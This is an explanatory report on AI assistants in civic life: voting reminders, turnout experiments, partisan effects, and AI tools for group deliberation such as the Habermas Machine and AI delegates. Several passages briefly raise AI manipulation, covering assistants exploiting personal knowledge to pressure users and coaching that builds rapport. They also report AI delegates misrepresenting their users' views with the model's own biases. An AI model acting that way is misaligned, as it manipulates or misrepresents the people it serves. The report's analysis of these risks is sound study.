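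One position is that an assistant should answer only what the user asks. This is the closest to what AI companies do in practice. OpenAI shows voting information in ChatGPT "when people ask about those topics", and Claude's election banner also appears only when a user asks about voting. The best argument for this position is respect for people who don't want to take part. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and to avoid paternalism. Not voting can be a considered choice. Jehovah's Witnesses abstain for religious reasons, and other people find every candidate unacceptable. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011) that citizens have no general duty to vote, and that those who would vote badly should stay at home. Someone can reject the second claim and still think an assistant shouldn't raise the subject with an adult who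 skips an election.

A second position is that the assistant should also offer a next step when a user raises a public problem. This would mainly help people who lack time, money or knowledge of procedure. A man whose bus route was cut may not know that a transit board made the decision or that it accepts comments by email, while a neighbour who plays golf with a board member knows both. An assistant that waits for the right question mostly helps people who already know what to ask. OpenAI hopes that AI tools will widen access to civic life across languages, education levels and backgrounds. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* makes a similar case for voting advice, because chatbots can adjust to what a person knows and answer almost any question without judging them.

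The third position is that an assistant should remind all eligible users to register and vote. Civic groups make most of the arguments for it. Democracy Works wants to help people "vote in every election, every time", and its TurboVote service sent 13.5 million reminders for the 2026 midterms. Democracy Works' *Civic Engagement Is For All Of Us* explains that even people who follow politics forget elections. National Voter Registration Day's *Thousands of Organizations Find Common Ground in Voter Participation* (2026) describes a campaign, joined by more than 2,000 organisations, to give everyone the chance to be heard. TurboVote reminds people who sign up, so an assistant that reminded every user would go further.

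The main argument for encouraging people to take part is political equality. In 1997 the political scientist Arend Lijphart argued that low turnout usually means unequal turnout, because poorer and less educated people are the first to stop voting, and that politicians then have less reason to listen to them. He proposed compulsory voting, which is a much stronger measure than a reminder from an assistant.

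### The Facebook experiment

The best-known test of an online reminder is by Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. It covered every adult in the United States who opened Facebook on November 2, 2010, the day of that year's midterms. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

- About 60 million people saw a message at the top of their news feed that encouraged them to vote. It had a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and the faces of up to six friends who had done so.
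- About 611,000 people saw the same message without the faces.
- About 613,000 people saw no message.

The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records, which show whether a person voted but not for whom. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' faces than among people who saw nothing. The message without the faces had an estimated effect of zero.

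Bond and colleagues also looked at the friends of people who saw the message. For each close friend who had seen it, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote, an effect only just outside the range expected from chance. They estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through close friends. The total of 340,000 was about 0.14 percent of the voting-age population. It excludes registered voters whom the researchers couldn't match to the records, which is probably why the direct effect is much less than 0.39 percent of 60 million.

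An assistant's reminder would be more like the plain message, whose estimated effect was zero. People talk with assistants in private, so there are no friends' faces to show, and nobody else sees that a user has voted. But the estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.55 points, so the plain message could have raised turnout as much as the one with faces, or slightly reduced it.

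The experiment also shows why researchers should check voting records, since some people who click an "I Voted" button or tell a survey that they will vote do not vote. Compared with the plain message, the faces raised the share of people who clicked the button by 2.08 percentage points, but raised actual voting by only 0.39 points.

### What trials of chatbots have found

The most encouraging result comes from Resistbot, a chatbot that predates today's language models and lets people send messages to their elected officials by text. *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout* (Mann, 2020) reports that turnout rose by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election when Resistbot reminded its users to vote and told them where and when they could. Experiments in 2018 had found smaller increases. The 2019 increase is large for an impersonal message, but Resistbot's users had already chosen to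 contact politicians through it. A reminder might have less effect on people who use an assistant for unrelated tasks.

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave 1,463 voters in California's 2024 election either the state's official voter guide or a language-model chatbot that used it to answer questions, then quizzed them on a ballot measure. On questions whose answers lay deep in the guide, chatbot users made errors 11 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for guide users. Chatbot users were also more likely to look up other measures when they didn't have to (12 percent against 7).

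The chatbot had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted. Among those who answered the final survey, the estimated effect on voting on the assigned measure was −0.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −5 to 4. A study like this couldn't detect an effect the size of Facebook's. To have a good chance of detecting a rise of 0.4 points, researchers need roughly 250,000 people in each group if about half would vote anyway. Few organisations other than the AI companies could run a trial that large. The comparison group in California also had a good source of information, so the study couldn't show whether a chatbot is better than nothing.

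Other trials have measured intention to vote or knowledge rather than turnout. People who used the AI voter guide in Stanford's 2024 test reported a stronger intention to vote than the comparison group. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party affiliation to talk with a voting advice chatbot. The chatbot improved participants' knowledge, and Sevi hoped that clearer information might help close the turnout gap between young and old. *BallotBot* suggests that better knowledge may not be enough to get people to vote.

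Older voting advice applications have been studied for longer. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies, with more than 70,000 users in nine countries, which concluded that these websites significantly increased turnout. But people who are already keen to vote are more likely to use such a site, so studies that don't assign users at random may overstate its effect.

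The nearest evidence on encouraging people to contact officials is about petitions. The rise in signing that Hackenburg and colleagues measured came mostly from people who already supported the cause. Telling the AI models to help people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, compared with 16.2 for telling them to give facts about the issue. This suggests that a date and a link may do more than another argument for someone who already cares. However, the researchers paid participants and told the models to press for a signature, which is very different from only offering a link.

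*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) repeated the design of the Facebook experiment using language models to simulate voters. Such a simulation can help researchers plan a trial, but it can't show how real people would respond. No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used official records to test whether a general assistant changed turnout or registration, or counted how many of the assistant's users later contacted an official. The third position therefore relies on evidence from other technologies, where the most relevant results range from no effect to 1.8 points.

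### How a nonpartisan reminder can help one party

Suppose an assistant has 10 million users who are eligible to vote, and it shows all of them the same reminder. The reminder names no party and raises turnout by 0.4 percentage points, so 40,000 more people vote. Of these, 55 percent choose Party A and 45 percent choose Party B. Party A gains 22,000 votes and Party B gains 18,000, so the reminder improves Party A's margin by 4,000:

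margin = users × rise in turnout × (A's share − B's share) = 10,000,000 × 0.004 × 0.10 = 4,000

These numbers are invented, although the rise in turnout is about what Bond and colleagues found for the message with faces. The 4,000 votes would rarely matter if they were spread across a whole country, but they sometimes would in a single state. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

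The added voters could split unevenly for two reasons. More of Party A's supporters may use the assistant, or the reminder may work better on them, perhaps because more of them would otherwise have stayed at home.

| Invented case | Party A's supporters | Party B's supporters | Gain for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of A's supporters use the assistant | 5.5 million users, turnout up 0.4 points: 22,000 votes | 4.5 million users, turnout up 0.4 points: 18,000 votes | 4,000 |
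| A's supporters respond more | 5 million users, turnout up 0.44 points: 22,000 votes | 5 million users, turnout up 0.36 points: 18,000 votes | 4,000 |

Showing the reminder to everyone therefore doesn't make its effect neutral, but it does prevent a larger advantage for one party. In the second case, if the company showed the reminder only to Party A's supporters, Party A would gain 22,000 votes instead of 4,000. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain warned in 2014 that Facebook could influence an election this way without its users noticing. A rule that everyone sees the same message stops the company from targeting one party's supporters, and outsiders can test whether the company follows it.

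It's also hard to predict which party a reminder to vote would help. According to Split Ticket's *How did Democrats win Wisconsin in 2025* (2025), people who voted only in presidential years used to favour Democrats, so Republicans usually had an advantage in other elections. But in Wisconsin's elections of 2022, 2023 and 2025, the people who turned out were much more Democratic than the state as a whole. A reminder that brought out occasional voters might once have helped Democrats there and could now help Republicans. This unpredictability makes it less likely that a company chose the reminder to help a party, but the reminder could still help one party in a particular race.

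Supporters of reminders can reply that doing nothing has a partisan effect too. In the example, Party B does better without the reminder because 40,000 people stay at home. Parties also send their own reminders. Deseret News (2026) reports that a group aligned with Democrats hired Convos, a company that answers voters' texts with AI, for a Wisconsin Supreme Court race. Convos messaged more than a million voters and had over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. The group's candidate, Chris Taylor, won easily, although that doesn't show that the texts raised turnout. A reminder to everyone would at least reach people no campaign thinks are worth contacting.

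This reply is good, but it leaves out who makes the decision. An election office that sends a reminder to every household may also shift the result, but it answers to the public and has to follow the law. A company can start, reword or drop a reminder without anyone's permission. The Office of Rep. Lawler's *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election* (2026) raised the worry about the scale of voting advice with the heads of seven AI companies, and the same worry applies to reminders.

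An assistant also usually doesn't know which users are eligible to vote. A reminder sent to every user would reach noncitizens, who commit a crime if they vote in a federal election and can be deported for it. An assistant that reminds people to vote should therefore say who is eligible and link to the official rules.

If a company wants to remind everyone to vote, it should publish the wording and dates in advance, show the same message in every state, and let outsiders check who received it. Sending reminders only to people who sign up, as TurboVote does, is safer because it respects their choice and gives the company less influence over who votes. But those people probably intend to vote already, so this would do less for political equality.

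### Why companies ban discouragement but don't require encouragement

OpenAI bans demobilisation and Anthropic bans misleading voting information, but neither requires an assistant to encourage people to take part. OpenAI's stated goal is for people to "participate freely in elections and make their own decisions", which allows them to decide not to vote.

There are good reasons to treat a duty not to mislead voters differently from a duty to encourage them. An assistant can avoid misleading voters in every conversation, but a duty to encourage them has no obvious limit. It might apply to every school board election, and the assistant's developer would have to decide how many reminders are enough. The harm also differs, because someone who gets a false date may miss the election and can't undo that, while someone who gets no encouragement can still vote.

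A company that set out to raise turnout might also adopt unpleasant methods, because some work very well. Before a Michigan primary in 2006, the political scientists Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent people a letter that listed which of their neighbours had voted in past elections and promised an updated list after the primary. Turnout rose by about 8 percentage points, roughly 20 times the effect of the Facebook message. An assistant that remembers what a user has said about her family and job could apply even more personal pressure.

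The rules still favour participation, since OpenAI's ban might cover even an honest leaflet calling for an election boycott. A narrower ban on deception, intimidation and hidden targeting would treat calls to vote and calls not to vote alike. It would also cover dishonest encouragement, such as telling Americans that they can be fined for not voting.

Under a narrower ban, a campaign could use AI to send the other side's supporters true but disheartening messages, such as a poll that shows their candidate 20 points behind. OpenAI's broader ban prohibits this, which is probably the best argument for keeping it. The ban should make an exception for people who openly argue that others should join them in not voting, since they are taking part in a political argument themselves.

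### Three users

A man types, "Voting is pointless. Nothing ever changes here." He hasn't asked a question, but he has raised the subject, so even an assistant that sticks to what the user brings up can discuss it. A standard reminder would give him the registration deadline and ignore what he said. Telling him that every vote counts would be misleading, because a single vote almost never decides a large election. A better answer would be:

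> You're right that one vote almost never decides a big election, though it's more likely to decide a small one. In 2017 a race for Virginia's House of Delegates ended in a tie, and officials drew the winner's name from a bowl. Some people vote anyway to show what they support, and some stay home because they don't want to back anyone on the ballot. What were you hoping would change?

The answer gives him a reason on each side, and the question at the end lets him decide whether to go on. If he says his rent keeps rising, the assistant can tell him who sets the rules on rent and what he could do besides voting. If he says he has made up his mind, the assistant should drop the subject and not bring it up again the next day.

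Another user writes that the city has closed her bus route and that she now walks 40 minutes home from work in the dark. Her first problem is getting home, so the assistant should start by looking for another route. It can then go beyond what she asked with one sentence that takes only a moment to read: "The transit board takes comments until Friday, and I can help you write one." The second position works best in a case like this, because she is already angry and may only need to know the deadline and where to send a comment. Reminding her to vote would be irrelevant unless the buses are on the ballot. If she ignores the offer, the assistant shouldn't repeat it.

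Offering next steps can also be unfair if the assistant treats only one side's complaints as public problems. It might suggest writing to the council when a user complains about a closed bus route, but only sympathise when another complains that a new bus lane has taken away his parking space. Testers can check for this by giving the assistant matched complaints from opposite sides.

A user who asks only "Where do I vote?" has almost certainly decided to vote already, so encouragement would add little. The assistant should give her the address for her precinct, the opening hours, what identification to bring and a link to the official page. The hours and the identification go beyond her literal question, but she needs them to vote. The assistant shouldn't add a line about civic duty or ask whom she supports. If the election is weeks away, the assistant could offer to remind her on the day.

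## Can AI improve how groups deliberate and decide?

AI can help a small group write a statement that more of its members endorse, and it can sort thousands of residents' comments into a readable report. There is much less evidence that AI leads groups to better decisions, or that an AI agent can speak for someone who is absent.

Most of this work concerns deliberation, meaning discussion in which people exchange reasons to reach a considered collective view or decision. Wide participation, equal influence and careful discussion are hard to achieve together, a conflict the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. For example, an election includes everyone without requiring any discussion, and a group of 12 that deliberates well still leaves nearly everyone out. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could ease this conflict in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

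### How the Habermas Machine works

The approach largely goes back to the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had small groups of British adults, usually five people, use it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

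1. Each participant privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and, usually, a reason.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the most promising drafts.
5. The participants rank those drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
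6. The participants criticise the winner in writing, the models produce revised statements, and everyone ranks again.

The cycle could continue, but the experiments stopped after one round of criticism. The participants never talk to one another. The system works like a mediator who meets each person in private and then makes a proposal to all of them.

Suppose a parent, a shelter worker and a retired neighbour are discussing the shelter on our resident's street, and the model has drafted three statements. Statement A is to open the shelter as planned, B is to open it but let guests stay until 9 a.m., and C is to look for another site.

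| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | C | B | A |
| Shelter worker | A | B | C |
| Retired neighbour | B | C | A |

Each statement is one person's first choice, so counting only first choices gives a three-way tie. Comparing the statements in pairs breaks the tie in favour of B. It beats both of the others by two to one, because the parent and the neighbour prefer it to A, and the worker and the neighbour prefer it to C.

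The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which always picks the statement that beats every other statement head-to-head, if one exists. If three statements form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, the method in effect ignores the narrowest majority. It also keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters because a model can easily write the same proposal several times in different words.

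One wrong prediction can change the result. If the second model wrongly predicts that the neighbour prefers C to B, then C beats both other statements and wins. Having people rank the drafts themselves limits this risk, but they can only rank the drafts the system shows them.

### What the experiments found

The experiments had 5,734 participants. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six. They trained one member of each group as the mediator and promised that person a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

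The system's 12-point lead over amateur mediators is modest, and the study doesn't show how the system would compare with a professional. The larger practical difference was speed, since the system took seconds and the amateurs took several minutes.

The researchers also measured how much each group agreed before and after. Their index subtracts the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. It rose by about 8 points on average. If nobody is neutral, that corresponds to about four people in every 100 moving to their group's larger side. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement didn't change when other participants only read and rated one another's opinions, so the group statements seem to have caused the increase.

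For a more realistic test, the team held an online citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary people chosen by lot to reflect the population, who discuss public questions. In the spring of 2023, its 200 members met for an hour a week for three weeks to discuss nine questions. Agreement within groups rose much as before. On five questions, there was some evidence that views across the whole assembly shifted in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for instance, rose from 60 to 75 percent. Views on Brexit changed little.

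A group can agree more without making a better decision. Real assemblies usually hear from experts first, but this one did not. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes a way to describe how democratic an AI system is, notes that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants at all. If four of five members believe a false crime figure about the shelter, the group statement may well repeat it.

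In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues are cautious about moving from groups of five to whole towns. They warn that a statement written to please thousands of people could be short and bland, and that nobody can easily check whether it reflects 1,000 opinions or includes some that the model made up. They suggest an approach that still needs testing: split 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and combine the tables' statements in stages so that people can inspect every step. They also don't know whether participants would write honestly once a real decision depended on the outcome, since someone might exaggerate an opinion to pull the statement their way.

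### Mapping what a whole county thinks

A consultation can also use AI to show what different groups support, instead of looking for a single statement. On Polis, an open-source platform, people post short statements and vote on each other's. The software then groups people who vote alike and shows which statements each group supports.

One simple way to find common ground in these votes is to score each statement by its support in the group that likes it least. Suppose a town has one opinion group of 200 people and another of 100. Building a new car park gets 90 percent support in the large group and 30 percent in the small one, so it scores 30. Running buses later gets 65 percent in the large group and 60 percent in the small one, so it scores 60. The car park has more support overall, 70 percent to 63, but the later buses rank first because most people in both groups support them.

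The best-known recent case is in Warren County, Kentucky, where the fast-growing city of Bowling Green is preparing a 25-year plan. The county worked with a local consultancy, the nonprofit behind Polis, and Google's technology incubator, Jigsaw. From February 14 to March 17, 2025, it asked anyone who lived, worked or spent time there what they wanted to see in those 25 years, according to Apolitical, a network for public servants. Government Technology reports that 7,890 residents took part and cast more than a million votes. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports 3,940 ideas.

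Jigsaw's Sensemaker tool, which runs on Google's Gemini models, then grouped the ideas by theme and measured how much agreement each attracted. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes the resulting report, which had 12 topics and 70 subtopics, and explains how local leaders used it to set priorities and recommend projects. Jigsaw says the tool did in minutes what would otherwise have taken months.

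The million votes work out at roughly 130 per person, so the average participant judged only about 3 percent of the ideas. The average idea received about 250 votes, which is enough to show whether it was popular among participants but not whether it was popular in the county. The organisers collected no demographic information, and one of them told Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050* that this made it difficult to know who was and wasn't participating. Nearly 8,000 people took part, far more than would fit in a council chamber, but they were volunteers, and AI analysis can't correct for groups that stayed away.

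A national project called We the People used the same platform but chose its participants. The pollster Scott Rasmussen told PBS that it randomly selected about 2,500 people from every congressional district, balanced by age, race, party and education. Its results should better reflect the public as a whole, but not everyone who is interested can take part.

Governments elsewhere are trying similar tools. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) covers 50 cases from 22 countries and sorts the uses into nine types, such as translation, moderation and making sense of responses. People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation* mentions a chatbot that collects residents' opinions in Bogotá and a tool in Derry that helps facilitators find common ground in a community dialogue. In most of these uses, people still do the deliberating and use AI for administrative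 work, as Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) recommends.

### A short list that represents everyone

When people disagree deeply, a single statement they can all accept may have little substance. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a model to write a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the population. Suppose 100 people describe their views on abortion and the list has room for five statements. The model looks for a statement that a group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. The procedure assigns the statement to those 20, sets them aside and repeats the search with the other 80.

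The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. If at least 20 of the 100 people would all rate the same statement 8 or higher out of 10, even one that nobody has written yet, then at least one of them is assigned a statement that he or she rates 8 or higher. The same holds for any other rating. In general, with *n* people and *k* statements, the guarantee covers any group of at least *n*/*k* people.

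The guarantee prevents the list from ignoring a large, united group altogether, but it ensures a good statement for only one of the group's 20 members, and it doesn't cover a group of ten. The proof also assumes that the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best possible statement, which no real model does.

Fish and colleagues therefore tested the results on people. They drew five statements from one sample of 100 Americans, then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements. Of the second group, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The result is strong for a difficult subject, but it comes from one small trial.

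Giving each statement an equal share of people also keeps the list from misrepresenting how opinion is divided. If 90 percent of a town supports a plan and 10 percent opposes it, a list with one statement for each side makes the town look evenly split. A later paper with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), uses this kind of example to argue that an opinion's share of the list should match its share of the people. In a list of ten statements, nine would represent the plan's supporters and one would represent its opponents.

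### Can an AI agent speak for an absent citizen?

All these methods still take people's time. Some researchers want to give each person an AI delegate, an agent that learns its user's views and takes part on the user's behalf. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public online platform for such agents. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It then joins discussions by itself, writes an opinion, ranks possible group statements and sometimes proposes one. The user can correct any of this later. When the paper was written, the platform had 159 agents and 140 deliberations.

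The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Within a discussion, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical in meaning. The average was 0.649 when agents had first interviewed their users on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic influenced the opinions. The size of the gap between the two averages is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who completed one may already have had more distinctive views.

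Users could have caught such mistakes, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform ever revised one. Some of the rest may have been satisfied, while others probably never looked, even though the platform emailed them each week about something their agent had done. In a real decision, an official could easily mistake the lack of revisions for approval.

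Researchers have also tried simulating deliberation with AI agents alone. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) simulated a 2017 South Korean exercise in which a panel of citizens spent three days discussing whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents were based on real panel members' survey records, but they didn't reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. Letting the agents debate didn't consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each one think alone.

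Such errors can go in either direction. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that simulated groups overstated agreement on a problem-solving exercise. But in its small test with 20 people on the ethics of AI in hiring, discussion brought job hunters and others much closer together, and two of the three simulations reproduced only about a third of that change. An official who used a simulation to predict how residents would respond to the shelter wouldn't know whether it overstated or understated their agreement.

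### Does vague wording buy the agreement?

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) suspect that people may endorse AI-written statements because the statements are vague enough to hide disagreement. For example, everyone on our resident's street could support "safety for children and compassion for people in need" and be no closer to deciding about the shelter.

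Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this with data from Polis and the Habermas Machine. They count a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it would allow in particular cases. If *x* is the share of raters who think that a statement allows a certain action, the score for that case is:

ambiguity = 4 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

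The score is 1 when raters split evenly, 0.36 when 90 percent of them agree, and 0 when all of them agree. A statement's overall score is the average across many cases.

In four Polis consultations, more ambiguous statements did not get significantly more support across opposing groups. The Habermas Machine's more ambiguous statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

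This is a fairly good reply to the objection, but the ambiguity scores came from simulated raters. On 20 policies about speech at universities, those scores correlated at only 0.48 with real people's scores. A clear statement can also commit nobody to anything. Low and colleagues found that the statements their agents most recognised as their own tended to be general, while a model told to be specific wrote statements that were easier for a policymaker to use. They conclude that a designer has to trade one quality for the other. However, AI judges did the scoring, and they disagreed about how much is lost by being specific. One judged that agents preferred the specific statement to a standard summary only 26 percent of the time, and the other put it at 87 percent.

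Some critics object to seeking consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews this debate and cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted discussion designed to end in agreement. The software doesn't have to aim for agreement. A group statement can record that members agree about opening hours and disagree about the site, which would give the council a useful agenda. Curto (2026), in *KITA AI*, presents a system in which AI agents play the people a policy would affect and report where they disagree. This may help officials notice a group they had forgotten, but it doesn't consult the people the agents represent.

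### What happens to minority views

An AI summary can leave out an important point that few people raised. Lazar and Manuali cite evidence that language models summarise frequent ideas well but often miss unusual ones. If 600 residents ask for more parking and two point out that the planned bus stop has no wheelchair ramp, a summary could easily mention only the parking.

The Habermas Machine did better than this objection suggests. Where members disagreed, the minority made up 29 percent of the group on average. The researchers estimated from the wording that the first statements gave the minority's views a weight of 0.29, equal to its share of the group. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 0.36. But participants' own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

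These figures measure how far a statement leaned to each side, not whether it kept a particular person's reason. They also come from groups of about five, where one dissenter is a fifth of the group. In the plan for 100 tables of ten, if one person at each table holds a view, it has 100 supporters but could disappear in the first stage. The best protection is to publish the original comments with the summary, link each conclusion to the comments behind it, and have a person read the comments that fit no theme.

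### Who writes the instructions

Whoever runs the system chooses the question, the instructions for drafting and the voting rule, and each of these can change the result. In the shelter example, a designer who told the model to draft only statements that keep the planned site would have removed C before anyone voted. Lazar and Manuali add that the losing side can recount an ordinary vote but can't inspect how a language model arrived at a statement. They think this gives the losers less reason to accept the outcome.

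Tessler and colleagues reply that the voting rule, at least, is a known formula, and that organisers could adjust it openly, for example to give minorities more weight. They also suggest showing participants how the model expects them to vote, so that they can correct it. In the 2024 experiments, people supplied the final rankings, and anyone with those rankings could have checked the count. The drafting is harder to check, so a council that uses such a system should publish the instructions and let participants add their own statements to the ballot, as they can in Polis. The researchers leave open who should train and run the system. An elected council has more right to do so than a technology company, but a council that wants the shelter built is not neutral either.

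### The value of deciding for oneself

Lazar and Manuali argue that even a perfect delegate couldn't replace taking part in politics, which is valuable in itself and helps people develop as citizens. Meeting opponents can also change what a person wants, and an agent working from an earlier interview can't have that experience on its user's behalf. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal decisions and use them to help people find information and discuss politics informally. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM commentary on the 2024 experiments, similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

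Habermolt's designers argue that most people currently take no part in group decisions, and that an AI delegate might give them some influence. For example, a delegate might represent the views of a nurse who works nights and will not attend the hearing on the shelter. The designers acknowledge, however, that agents that misrepresent their users could distort a decision while appearing to show broad participation.

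The objection is strong against delegates that act unsupervised but much weaker against the other tools. People who used the Habermas Machine did their own writing, criticising and voting. An agent that tells the nurse about the consultation and helps her answer in ten minutes would keep her involved. An agent that answers without telling her gives the council a guess about her views, and the evidence so far suggests that the guess may largely reflect the model's biases.

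### One assistant and one citizen

An assistant that hears only our resident's side of the shelter dispute can't find common ground between the two sides. It could invent a shelter worker for her to debate, but simulated citizens have been poor substitutes for real ones. If she wants to know what the other side thinks, the assistant should quote the public record, or say that any objections it suggests are its own guesses.

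The round of criticism also works well with one person. Before the resident answers a consultation, the assistant can summarise her view in two sentences and ask what it got wrong. It can also ask what a good facilitator would, such as "Would you accept the site if guests could stay until 9?" Tessler and colleagues think this kind of coaching could help people who find it hard to put their views into words. They also warn that private coaching builds rapport, which makes manipulation easier. There are also no other group members to see a slanted statement and reject it. The assistant should therefore ask about her reasons without supplying new ones, unless she wants suggestions.

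The assistant should not use its training data to tell her what "residents want". If the city has published consultation results, the assistant can report them, along with how many people answered and whether they volunteered. If a consultation is still open, it should give her the link and the closing date and leave the voting to her.
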